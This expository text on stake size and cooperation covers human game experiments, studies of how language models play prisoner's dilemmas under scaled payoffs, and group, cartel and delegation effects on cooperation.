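Higher stakes can change behaviour in other games. In ultimatum games in Slovakia, Slonim and Roth offered up to 1,500 crowns when the average monthly income was 5,500. Proposers offered about the same share as at lower stakes, but responders rejected unfair offers less often. Cameron found the same pattern in Indonesia with stakes of up to three months' income. In an Indian village, Andersen and colleagues varied the sum from 20 rupees, less than two hours' wages, to 20,000 rupees, about 1,600 hours' wages. The share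 offered and the rejection rate both fell as the sum rose. This supports Rabin's intuition that people find it harder to turn down an unfair share when the sum is large.

Johansson-Stenman and colleagues varied the stakes of a trust game in Bangladesh. In the game, one player sends money that grows on the way, and the other decides how much to return. When the sums were larger, senders trusted less, but recipients responded no differently. This suggests that higher stakes can make people less willing to risk trusting someone without changing how willing they are to repay trust.

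Camerer and Hogarth reviewed a wide range of experiments with different incentives and concluded that larger stakes usually have little effect on average behaviour but tend to reduce the differences between individuals. The logit model would predict roughly this for a group that includes both selfish people and altruists.

### The same people at several stakes

Nearly all of these experiments and shows compare different people at different stakes. Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues (2016) instead had the same people play a prisoner's dilemma for several amounts, and believed theirs was the first experiment to do so.

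Each player received a sum of money, e, and chose whether to keep it or give it to a partner. The experimenters doubled any money a player gave. If both players gave, each ended up with R = 2e. If both kept their money, each had P = e. If only one gave, the player who kept the money ended up with T = 3e and the giver with S = 0.

| Sum received, e | T | R | P | S | TEMPT | RISK | EFF | K-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
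| ¥300 | ¥900 | ¥600 | ¥300 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| ¥800 | ¥2,400 | ¥1,600 | ¥800 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| ¥1,500 | ¥4,500 | ¥3,000 | ¥1,500 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Giving costs the player e and brings the partner 2e, whatever the partner does. An altruist should therefore give at every stake if they value the partner's money at least half as much as their own, and never otherwise. Their expectations about the partner don't matter, which makes this an unusually clean test of the effect of scale.

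In the first experiment, 479 residents of a Tokyo suburb and the surrounding area, aged 20 to 59, played with all three sums, worth about $2.50, $6.70 and $12.50. They played each game in three roles: choosing at the same time as the partner, choosing first, and choosing second. Partners changed every time. Second movers decided in advance how to respond to either choice by the first mover.

Cooperation fell sharply as the stakes rose. With ¥300, 84.6 percent cooperated when both players chose at the same time, 90.8 percent cooperated as first movers, and 81.8 percent returned cooperation as second movers. When players chose at the same time, three quarters of those who kept the ¥1,500 had given the ¥300. We can infer that at least 39 percent gave the ¥1,500, so cooperation fell by at most about 45 percentage points from the smallest stake to the largest.

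Mistakes by selfish players can't explain this pattern, because in the logit model such mistakes never raise cooperation above 50 percent. Practice doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. Everyone played the three sums in increasing order, so they had the most practice when they played for the largest sum, but the decline with practice that Gächter and colleagues found was much smaller.

The fixed order causes another problem. People chose what to do with the ¥300 before they reached the larger sums, so comparing it with those sums can explain their generosity only if they knew the larger sums were coming.

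A second experiment removed this difficulty. 162 students each played 30 games, each with a different partner. They received ¥100 in ten of the games, ¥200 in ten and ¥400 in ten, in random order, and learned nothing about the results between games. Cooperation again fell steeply as the stakes rose, even though the largest sum was close to the smallest in the first experiment.

Students cooperated in 45 percent of these games on average. The 48 people of similar age in the first experiment had cooperated 47 percent of the time, for sums nearly four times as large on average. If people responded to the amount itself, the students should have cooperated more, because they were playing for much less. A comparison with only 48 people in one group could have missed a difference of about 10 points, but the drop within each experiment was clear.

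### One game at ¥1,000

For people who gave ¥300 but kept ¥1,500, comparing the two amounts could have made giving the smaller one more attractive or giving the larger one less attractive. To find out which, Yamagishi and colleagues looked at how 434 of the people from the first experiment behaved in a single game with ¥1,000, where they could give any multiple of ¥100.

They gave 31.9 percent of the money on average, which is closer to the cooperation rate for ¥1,500 than to the much higher rates for ¥300 and ¥800. Yamagishi and colleagues therefore argue that people cooperate more at the lower stakes when they see several stakes, and that they treat the highest stake much as they would if it were the only one.

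The next table shows what two groups did in the first experiment: those who gave all of the ¥1,000 in the single game, and those who gave none of it.

| Choice in the single game | People | Gave ¥300 | Gave ¥800 | Gave ¥1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the whole ¥1,000 | 40 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Gave nothing | 151 | 71.5% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

The people who gave everything hardly responded to the stakes. Among those who gave nothing, almost half had been willing to give the entire ¥800. A fixed moral value could explain this only if nearly all of those people valued it at between ¥800 and ¥1,000, which would be a strange coincidence.

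The comparison isn't exact, because the single game let people give part of the money. Someone who would give ¥400 out of ¥1,000 counts as 40 percent cooperative there, but has to give everything or nothing in the other games. Yamagishi and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't think it undermines their conclusion. They point out that how much people gave in the single game correlated more strongly with their choices at ¥1,500 (0.49) than at ¥300 (0.29). When they analysed all three stakes together, only the choice at the highest stake clearly predicted behaviour in the single game.

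### Buying a clear conscience when it is cheap

Yamagishi and colleagues call people who behave this way "moral bargain hunters". On their account, many people want to think of themselves as good, and cooperating gives them evidence that they are. Someone who plays once has no other price to compare with, but someone who plays for ¥300, ¥800 and ¥1,500 can see that ¥300 is a bargain. They can give the ¥300, feel they have behaved well, and keep the ¥1,500.

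In the model where cooperation has a fixed moral value, a person who plays only for a large sum should defect more than a person who plays only for a small one. In the bargain-hunting account, the size of the stake changes people's behavior only when they see both sums, which would explain why experiments that show each person only one stake usually find that its size has little effect.

A rival explanation is that people use small games to try out trusting others, and cooperate at low stakes because they fear exploitation less. Trusting a stranger with ¥300 is less risky than trusting one with ¥1,500, and people might also expect others to be more generous with small sums.

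Fear of exploitation can't be the whole explanation, because second movers also cooperated less at higher stakes when responding to a cooperative first mover. They ran no risk in that decision, since the partner's money would already be theirs. Of those who would keep the ¥1,500 after the partner had cooperated, about 60 percent would give the ¥300.

Caution may still be part of the explanation. The corresponding figure was 75 percent when players chose at the same time and 84 percent for first movers. Players in both of these riskier roles had to act without knowing what their partner would do, and the larger figures are consistent with some of them having been cautious as well as wanting to save money.

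No direct evidence supports the moral part of the account. Yamagishi and colleagues didn't measure how much people cared about their self-image or reputation, so they couldn't show that those who cared most were the ones who changed their behaviour. They also consider whether seeing several stakes made participants realise that the experimenters were studying their generosity. They argue that this would make the effect an artefact only if people don't care about being good outside the laboratory, and they think many people do care.

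Yamagishi and colleagues doubt that the account applies when something of supreme value is at stake. In a thought experiment inspired by Falk and Szech's work, people can pay a small sum to save a mouse, a larger sum to save a dog, or a still larger sum to save a human. They suspect that few people would pay to save the mouse but refuse to pay to save the human, because saving a mouse would not relieve the guilt of letting a person die.

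In the experiments, the harm done by keeping the money was also monetary and grew in exact proportion to the gain. Many participants still behaved as if cooperating in a small game could make up for defecting in a large one. Such offsetting is much less plausible when the harm in the large game is of a different kind.

### Deciding what counts as a large amount

The bargain hunter account can be right only if people judge one sum against another. Evidence from outside Yamagishi's laboratory suggests that they do, although not all of it concerns morality.

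A £500 prize on *Golden Balls* was worth more than a week's median earnings in Britain (£397 in 2009), but contestants treated it as trivial and usually split it. Van den Assem and colleagues call such sums "big peanuts" because they would matter in ordinary life but look tiny next to the show's other prizes. If cooperating makes a contestant look good on television, giving up £250 to do so may seem worthwhile when the prize could have been thousands of pounds.

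The show's rules allowed a more specific test. Before each final, the players drew five balls from a set of eleven. Most balls added money to the jackpot, but each "killer" ball divided the total so far by ten. The host always announced the highest jackpot the players could reach, which averaged about £51,000. Half of the actual jackpots were £4,300 or less. Two pairs could therefore play for the same amount after hearing very different maximums.

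In the earliest episodes, contestants playing for the same jackpot cooperated more when the announced maximum had been higher. Doubling the maximum raised the estimated cooperation rate by 12 points. A £4,300 jackpot apparently felt smaller to someone who had just heard it could have been £80,000 than to someone who had heard £40,000.

The effect faded as the series went on and wasn't statistically significant across all episodes combined. Van den Assem and colleagues suggest that later contestants had watched the show and already knew what a typical jackpot was, so they relied less on the number the host had just announced. This is plausible, but the researchers started looking for an effect of experience only after the overall result proved weak, so we should treat it as a hypothesis to test.

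Post and colleagues found something similar with *Deal or No Deal*, a show in which contestants choose between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. They ran two versions in a classroom, one with an average prize of €40 and a top prize of €500, and the other with an average of €400 and a top prize of €5,000. Within each version, students became more cautious as the sums at stake grew. But the students playing for ten times as much were no more cautious overall, and both groups behaved much like contestants on the television show, where the average prize was €400,000.

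This resembles the results of Yamagishi and colleagues. Behaviour changed with the stakes within each version of the game but not between versions. The choices involved only risk, with no partner to help or exploit, so a wish to feel moral doesn't affect the comparison of amounts.

People judge payoff ratios against one another too. Vlaev and Chater (2006) had participants play a series of prisoner's dilemmas with different values of K, and found that earlier games affected both their choices and their predictions of what others would do. Part of the effect came from contrast, as a game with a middling K seems more favourable to cooperation after games with a low K than after games with a high one. Participants also tended to repeat choices that had worked before.

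This supports Gächter and colleagues' suggestion that temptation stands out more to people who can compare several games.

The unit used to state payoffs can also matter. Furlong and Opfer (2009) found that people cooperated more when payoffs were given in cents than when the same payoffs were given in dollars. Raising a payoff from 3 cents to 300 cents increased cooperation, while raising it from 3 cents to $3 did not. Furlong and Opfer concluded that people respond more to the size of the numbers than to what the money can buy, and that they perceive numbers on a logarithmic scale.

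In these experiments larger numbers led to more cooperation, the opposite of what Yamagishi and colleagues found with larger sums. A logarithmic scale doesn't explain this by itself, because 300 and 500 are as far apart on it as 3 and 5. But the result shows that researchers who multiply the payoffs should keep the currency unit in mind. Changing a payoff from 5 to 500 changes how the game looks as well as how much it pays, and the two changes may have opposite effects on cooperation.

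### Another meaning of "relative"

TEMPT, K and the other indices measure payoffs relative to others in the same game, so they were the same at every stake in Yamagishi and colleagues' experiments. Yet cooperation fell sharply as the stakes rose. The participants seem to have compared each game's stakes with those of other games. A sum can therefore be large compared with what a person has seen before, even when the temptation to defect is no larger relative to the game's other payoffs.

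The effect of multiplying every payoff may therefore depend on which stakes people have seen. People who have played for only one prize may cooperate about as often whether it is the larger or the smaller one, while people who see both may cooperate less for the larger prize. If the single game at ¥1,000 is a fair guide, that is because they are unusually generous when the stakes look small, rather than unusually selfish when the stakes are high.

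## Do AI models play the same way when every payoff is multiplied?

A language model can't spend the points it plays for and, unlike a person playing for money, has no savings that make a large prize feel different from a small one. Multiplying every payoff by 10 changes only the numbers in the prompt, so a model that chose by comparing the payoffs with one another would play the same way.

Han and colleagues tested this with five commercial models. Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself and knew the number of rounds in advance. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and gave the payoffs as penalties to minimise, with T = 0, R = 2, P = 6 and S = 10. Counting penalties as negative payoffs gives a K-index of 0.40. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and used prompts in five languages. They also told each player either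 that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. The models made 200,000 decisions in 10,000 games.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative decisions at six of the ten factors, and the lowest and highest percentages across all ten.

| Model | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 43.5 | 40.7 | 40.1 | 37.1 and 45.2 |
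| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 54.0 | 57.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 65.3 | 43.8 and 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 69.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 68.2 | 68.2 and 87.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 41.1 | 39.9 and 49.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 44.0 | 80.9 | 87.7 | 65.4 | 86.5 | 27.4 and 91.0 |
| Average of the five | 47.7 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 62.4 | 57.1 | 60.2 | 47.7 and 63.1 |

Every model's cooperation rate changed by more than chance would explain, but in different directions. GPT and Grok cooperated more as the payoffs grew, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Claude's and Gemini's rates went up and down. The average therefore moved by only 15 percentage points, while Grok's rate moved by 64. When Grok was excluded, the analysis no longer showed a statistically significant effect of scale common to all the models, even though each of the other four still responded to it.

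Most of the change in cooperation happens at small factors. As the factor increased from 0.01 to 0.25, cooperation rose from 27 to 82 percent for Grok and from 44 to 64 percent for GPT. Above a factor of 1, the models have no pattern in common.

When playing in English, Grok cooperated in every round with payoffs multiplied by 10, in 72 percent of rounds at 100, and in every round at 1,000. This doesn't look like a response to higher stakes, since a player who found large stakes frightening or tempting would have no reason to treat 100 differently from both 10 and 1,000.

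The effect also differs from what Yamagishi and colleagues found in people, who cooperated less for larger sums when they could compare several sums. The models saw only one set of penalties in each game, so they had no smaller or larger game to compare it with. The effect already appeared in the first round, before either player had seen the other's move. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points across the ten factors.

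### Selfish players that cooperate

The instruction about character had some odd effects. The next table gives the cooperation rate of players told "You are cooperative" minus the rate of players told "You are selfish", in percentage points. At factors of 0.01 and 0.1, every payoff is 1 or less.

| Model | Factors of 0.01 and 0.1 | Factors of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
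| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

With small payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini followed the instruction, while it had almost no effect on GPT. At every scale, Qwen and Grok did the opposite of what they were told.

Han and colleagues think the interrogation story is the most likely reason for the behaviour of Qwen and Grok. A suspect can cooperate with the accomplice or with the authorities, and a model told to be cooperative may choose the authorities.

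The same effect would occur if a model read the penalties as rewards and tried to get the highest number instead of the lowest. The option that the researchers count as cooperation would then be the better choice for a selfish player, because it gives 10 instead of 6 if the other player defects and 2 instead of 0 if the other player cooperates. But two players who both chose the other option would get 6 each instead of 2. The game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, with the roles of the two options swapped.

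This mistake is easy to make. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. An earlier paper, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), uses the same table to test payoff scaling on three older models. It lists 10 as the temptation payoff, which is correct only if the numbers are rewards, but its option labels are correct only if the numbers are penalties.

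Han and colleagues checked that their software recorded the penalties correctly, but this doesn't show that the models understood them. If models misread fractions more often than whole numbers, some of the change at the low end would reflect confusion about the game rather than willingness to cooperate.

### What else could explain the effect of scale?

The prompt's interrogation story and line about character are the same whether the penalty for mutual cooperation is 0.02 or 2,000. If this text had a fixed weight in favour of cooperation, like the fixed moral value discussed earlier, cooperation should fall as the penalties grow. That might fit Qwen, but GPT and Grok cooperated more when the penalties were larger.

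The temptation payoff, T, also stays constant. It is 0, so multiplying the payoffs changes only the other three numbers. If a model favors a penalty of exactly zero, that outcome is possible at every scale, while the alternatives look trivial at one end of the scale and enormous at the other. Adding the same amount to every penalty before multiplying would remove the zero without changing K.

The way models process numbers may also matter. They read text in short pieces called tokens, and 0.06 splits into different tokens from 60. In a small check with Gemini, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about 1 point. Raising the factor from 0.1 to 1, with three decimal places throughout, changed it by about 10 points. The extra zero therefore doesn't explain the result, but other differences in how the numbers look might.

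The language of the prompt can reverse the effect. As the factor increased from 0.01 to 1, GPT's cooperation rate rose from 45 to 86 percent in English but fell from 75 to 55 percent in French. The faulty goal wording appears only in the Arabic and Chinese prompts, so it can't explain this difference, but it does make those two languages hard to compare with the others.

Companies also train their models differently after the initial training on text, which could explain why Qwen and Grok reversed the instruction about character at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest comparing versions of one model before and after this later training, and trying a version of the game that ranks the outcomes in words, without numbers.

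Three of the five models (Haiku, Nano and Flash-Lite) are small versions within their model families, and the version of Grok tested answered without a separate reasoning step. Larger models that reason at length might be less sensitive to the scale of the payoffs, but these results don't show whether they are.

### Changing the ratios instead

Models that respond sensibly to payoffs should cooperate less when the ratios between them make cooperation less attractive. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, using a repeated game with R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x. As x rises from 1 to 9, K falls from 0.82 to 0.05. The researchers asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of the previous round, asking each question 50 times.

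Four of the five models mostly became less cooperative as x rose. GPT-5 came close to always defecting at the highest values of x. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to a strategy that starts by defecting, GPT-4o became less forgiving, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated less after both players had defected, though the decline was not steady. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same strategy at every x below 10, defecting only after the other player had exploited it.

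The experiment can't show which ratio mattered. The temptation and the loss from being exploited both equal x, and the gain from mutual cooperation is 10 − x, so all three change together.

Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt could have a larger effect than changing the payoffs. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o then switched to defecting almost every time. Claude had barely reacted when K fell almost to zero, so its steady cooperation depended on not being told to maximize its own points. An older study, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), likewise found that GPT-4 defected less when cooperation had a better payoff, but that the story around the game also changed its choices.

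Newer models defect so often in one-shot games that payoffs have less room to affect their choices. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, and all except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The researchers then told the models how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 percent but not at all at 100 percent.

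Many of the models treated the similarity score, b, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. They usually assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. Cooperating then pays bR + (1 − b)S on average, while defecting pays P, so cooperation is at least as good when

b ≥ (P − S)/(R − S)

In our original game (T = 600, R = 500, P = 200, S = 90), the threshold is 110/410, or 0.27. Multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change it. The threshold also doesn't depend on the temptation payoff, T, because a player who reasons this way never expects to defect against a cooperator.

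Kundu and colleagues found that AI models responded to different payoffs fairly predictably and in ways close to a formal model of this kind of reasoning, especially when they reasoned for longer. This is some evidence that stronger reasoning makes choices depend more on the structure of the game. But they collected only ten answers for each condition, and the result concerns players who know how similar they are.

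### Large differences between models and between studies

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models, including some much larger than those in the scaling experiment. Across ten kinds of cooperation game, their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano) to 71.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6). The two small Claude models cooperated about 40 percent of the time and the four larger ones about 70 percent. Size may not explain the whole difference, because the small models also played against other language models, while the large ones played only against scripted strategies.

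Four of the games were prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, but the published rates combine them with other games, so we can't use those rates to measure the effect of temptation. The names of the games could also mislead, because the "mild" version has a lower K than the "harsh" one. The harsh version has T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives a K of 0.29. The mild version lowers T to 4 but also raises P to 2, which reduces the gain from cooperating, and its K is 0.25.

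The same model can behave very differently in two studies. In Pal and colleagues' basic experiment, Llama 3.3 70B always cooperated after a round of mutual cooperation. In Affonso's data, it cooperated only 14 percent of the time after the other player had cooperated, and 22 percent after the other had defected. Affonso's study covers more games and allows more randomness in the answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, neither study's figures should be taken as a measure of how cooperative Llama is in general.

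### Simulated rivals and automated negotiators

Anyone who simulates two rivals with language models has to choose a unit for the payoffs. Theorists often normalize payoffs, which doesn't affect their analysis. But with some of these models, a similar change of units could turn a mostly cooperative simulation into a mostly hostile one.

The models may also be poor stand-ins for rivals who watch each other. In Han and colleagues' games, all five models' choices depended more on their own previous choice than on the other player's. This gives a partner little reason to cooperate, because its choices hardly affect what the model does next. Qwen was even slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. In Affonso's games, however, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after its partner defected.

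A simulation can also produce a realistic average for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares models with people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a network, and finds that the models reproduced the group's cooperation but not the behaviour of individuals. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes keeping the payoffs fixed while varying the character, instructions and memory given to the model. The results on scale suggest varying the payoff unit too. This need not be expensive, as Han and colleagues' whole study cost less than $160.

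People who let a model negotiate for them face a more direct danger, because it might choose differently when a contract lists amounts in thousands of dollars rather than in dollars, or after an update. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent with GPT-5 Mini. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, also found large differences among seven leading models, and they warn that current tests give limited guidance about risks in real use. A sensible test would use the languages, amounts and instructions that the model will work with, and check that its choices change when the incentives change but not when only the units change.

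We can't infer from these results how the leaders of AI companies would decide. A model has no more to lose when the penalty in its prompt is 10,000 instead of 10. For a company, a prize a thousand times larger could decide whether it survives, and its leaders would have to answer to investors, employees and governments for the result.

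## Do results from individuals carry over to companies?

Most participants in the experiments so far decided alone, faced one other person and kept whatever they earned. Companies make decisions in meetings, often with several rivals to consider, and the results affect managers, staff and investors differently.

There is a reasonable case for applying the results to companies anyway. The thresholds for repeated games depend only on the payoffs and the discount factor, not on whether the player is a student or a corporation. Companies also face the same rivals for years and employ people to compare options, so they may follow incentives more consistently than someone seeing a payoff table for the first time. But in experiments, cooperation often changed a great deal when the players were groups, when there were more players, or when players had to answer to others.

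### Groups playing against groups

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons between individuals and groups in games that mix common and conflicting interests. Groups generally competed more than individuals. The gap was larger when group members made a joint decision, when participants could talk freely and when the conflict of interest was severe. It was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent reciprocate.

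*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) reports an experiment in which 398 students played a single round, either for themselves or as members of a group that supposedly decided by majority vote. Across all versions of the game, 74 percent of group members and 63 percent of individuals chose to compete, a small difference by psychologists' usual standards. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma version, the figures were 69 and 43 percent. The payoffs in that version work out to T = 80, R = 60, P = 40 and S = 20, so K is 0.33.

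Wildschut and Insko also asked participants why they had chosen as they did. Group members cared more than individuals did about earning a lot and about earning more than the other side, and they trusted the other side less. Playing as a group accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in the first rating, 9 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third. Groups therefore differed from individuals more in greed, in the broad sense of wanting to earn more or to win, than in fear. However, participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying their choice.

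Another way to separate greed from fear is to have an individual play against a group. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* explains that greed should increase with the size of one's own group, and fear with the size of the opposing group. *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group* reports the fewest competitive choices when two individuals met and the most when two groups met. Individuals facing groups and groups facing individuals fell in between, with no significant difference between them, which suggests that both motives contribute.

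The payoffs also affect the gap between groups and individuals. *When groups are more competitive than individuals* (Schopler, Insko and colleagues, 2001) varied how strongly the two sides' outcomes conflicted. Groups, especially groups of women, competed more as the conflict grew, but individuals did not. In a prisoner's dilemma where T − R equals P − S, as in Wildschut and Insko's ordinary version, a stronger conflict in this sense means a lower K. Other experiments have found that individuals also respond to K, so the safest reading is that groups respond more strongly.

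Real rivals are rarely equal, and Wildschut and Insko also tested unequal games. In one, the stronger player could change the weaker player's payoff by 40, while the weaker player could change the stronger player's by 20. Averaged over two kinds of inequality, stronger players competed 80 percent of the time and weaker players 65 percent. Wildschut and Insko attribute the difference to power, and report that stronger players cared more about winning.

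The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. The stronger player in this game gains 20 by defecting and loses 20 if the other defects, so mutual defection leaves it as well off as mutual cooperation. The same is true in the other unequal game, where both amounts are 40. The stronger player's K is therefore 0, while the weaker player's is still 0.33. If the leading company in a market would do about as well in open competition as under mutual restraint, we should expect it to be harder to persuade to accept restraint than its weaker rivals, whether or not power itself makes people greedy.

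All these students played only once. In Cooper and Kagel's *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, two-person teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals, and their cooperation was more stable. Discussion may help people work out what serves their own interest, which is to defect in a single round but can be to cooperate when the game continues. The 2003 review's smaller gap between groups and individuals against reciprocating opponents fits this explanation. Groups' greater competitiveness may shrink or reverse among companies that expect to keep dealing with each other, although a two-person team is very different from a company.

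### More rivals make cooperation riskier

Adding players usually changes the payoffs as well, so it is hard to isolate the effect of group size. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) avoided this problem by making each player's payoff depend on the fraction of the others who cooperated. With R = 14 and P = 10, a lone defector earned the same T and a lone cooperator the same S whether the group had two members or nine. The equilibrium threshold for the discount factor therefore stayed the same.

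Participants played 21 games in groups of changing size. Each game lasted a minute on average, and players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. Pairs cooperated 57 percent of the time, while groups of nine cooperated only 13 percent of the time. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more as the session went on. Larger groups did not, and they almost never got everyone to cooperate at once.

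The reason lies in the risk of starting to cooperate. Suppose each of the other players independently follows Grim with probability p and otherwise always defects. One defector is enough to end cooperation for everybody, so in a game with N players, cooperation survives the first round only with probability p^(N−1). Following Grim is at least as good as always defecting when

p^(N−1) × (R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S)

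The right-hand side is the expected gain from defecting in the first round, which doesn't depend on N. The left-hand side is the expected value of later cooperation, which shrinks with every extra player. The next table applies the formula to our original game (T = 600, R = 500, P = 200, S = 90) with p = 1/2.

| Players | Chance that all the others follow Grim | Even-odds threshold for δ | Average rounds needed |
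|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 in 8 | 0.74 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 1 in 32 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 in 256 | 0.99 | 91 |

Two companies and nine companies can therefore face the same payoff ratios and have very different prospects.

The calculation assumes that the other players decide independently. If they all cooperate or all defect together, perhaps because either all or none of them will sign an agreement, the chance that they all cooperate is p rather than p^(N−1), regardless of the number of players. Communication may bring players closer to that situation. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite two sets of experiments, one with groups of up to ten and one with groups of four, in which talking made cooperation easier.

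The payoffs still mattered in the larger games. Raising T from 18 to 22 lowered cooperation by about 12 percentage points on average, and lowering S from 6 to 2 lowered it by about 9. Both changes reduce K from 0.33 to 0.25 while leaving R and P alone, so temptation and the risk of exploitation each affected cooperation separately in these games. When T was 22, adding players no longer made a clear difference, probably because cooperation was already low.

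Companies can also take partial measures, such as slowing a project rather than stopping it. Martínez-Martínez and Normann ran further sessions in which participants set their level of cooperation with a slider. Cooperation was far lower than when participants chose between two options, even though the slider let them begin cautiously and build up trust. Too few players were willing to raise their own level first and wait for the others to follow.

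In single-round games, the effect of group size on cooperation depends on how the payoffs change as the group grows. Barcelo and Capraro (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, found that larger groups cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma but more in a public goods game. *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes* compares two ways of enlarging a public goods game. When the temptation grew with the group, average contributions fell from 13.6 units in groups of four to 11.0 in groups of 20. When the gain from cooperation grew instead, groups of 20 contributed 14.1 units, about as much as groups of four. But even when the temptation grew, groups of 40 did not contribute significantly less than groups of four, so contributions did not fall steadily with group size.

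### Undercutting a cartel

A cartel is the closest business equivalent of the repeated game. Suppose n companies sell the same product, agree on a high price and share a total profit of V in each period. Each earns V/n. A company that secretly undercuts the others takes nearly all of V once, after which a price war leaves nobody with any profit. With R = V/n, T = V and P = 0, the equilibrium threshold is

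δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

This is 0.50 for two companies and 0.75 for four. The size of the market, V, cancels out.

A single large order still makes undercutting more tempting, as any unusually large round does. With δ = 0.9, a cartel of two can hold together through an order up to nine times the usual size, but a cartel of four can do so only up to three times the usual size.

Laboratory market experiments broadly support the prediction about the number of companies. In the research that Martínez-Martínez and Normann review, players acting as competing companies rarely cooperated fully in groups larger than three, hence the title of one paper, "Two Are Few and Four Are Many". The theory is less uniform than the example suggests, since in some standard models having more companies lowers the threshold.

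Laboratory markets are a poor guide to how managers in a real cartel weigh the gain from undercutting against the size of the market. To measure that, researchers would have to know what each member could have earned by cheating, which cartels try to hide. Successful cartels are also the least likely to be discovered. The theory predicts that managers respond to the ratio rather than the amount, but laboratory markets can't confirm this for real cartels.

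### Who bears the payoffs?

The person who decides for a company receives only part of what the company gains or loses, and the ratios that person faces can differ from the company's. Suppose a company's payoffs are those of our original game, and consider four people with an interest in the result:

| Who | T | R | P | S | Normalized gain | Normalized loss | K-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
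| Manager who receives 1% of profits | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Same manager, who also loses 2 if the rival exploits the company | 6 | 5 | 2 | −1.1 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| Employee who receives whatever the company earns above 450 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Investor who owns 1% of both companies | 6.9 | 10 | 4 | 6.9 | – | – | – |

The first manager faces the same ratios as the company, at a hundredth of the scale. The second might lose a bonus or a job after being outmanoeuvred, so this manager's risk from cooperating is almost three times the company's. The employee's pay is roughly like a stock option, worth something only if the company does well, so the normalized gain from defecting is six times the company's and being exploited costs nothing. The investor has no dilemma, because restraint by either company raises the combined profit whatever the other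 does.

These figures are only illustrations, but they show why we can't infer a company's temptation from its total profits. A government that changed the market's payoffs might have little effect on a manager whose bonus depended on something else.

Experiments on delegation have mostly studied a different pressure, the need to answer to one's own side. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015), 236 female students played one round after talking to their opponent by video for a minute. Some played for themselves, and others played for a team of three that would share its earnings. Half the students in each condition expected to discuss their choice afterwards with the people seated on their side of the laboratory.

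| | Expected to discuss the choice | Expected to remain anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Played for themselves | 14% competed | 17% competed |
| Played for a team | 50% competed | 26% competed |

Team members competed nearly twice as much when they had to explain themselves, but having to do so made no clear difference to individuals. Team members were also much more likely to believe that the people on their side wanted them to compete. Pinter, Insko and colleagues likewise found in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* that leaders who answered to their group were more competitive than individuals.

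We might therefore expect executives who answer to a board to compete harder than they would in private. However, the pressure seems to depend on what people think their side wants. A board that made clear it wanted restraint might lead its executives to compete less, though neither experiment tested this.

### Beyond the stakes anyone has tested
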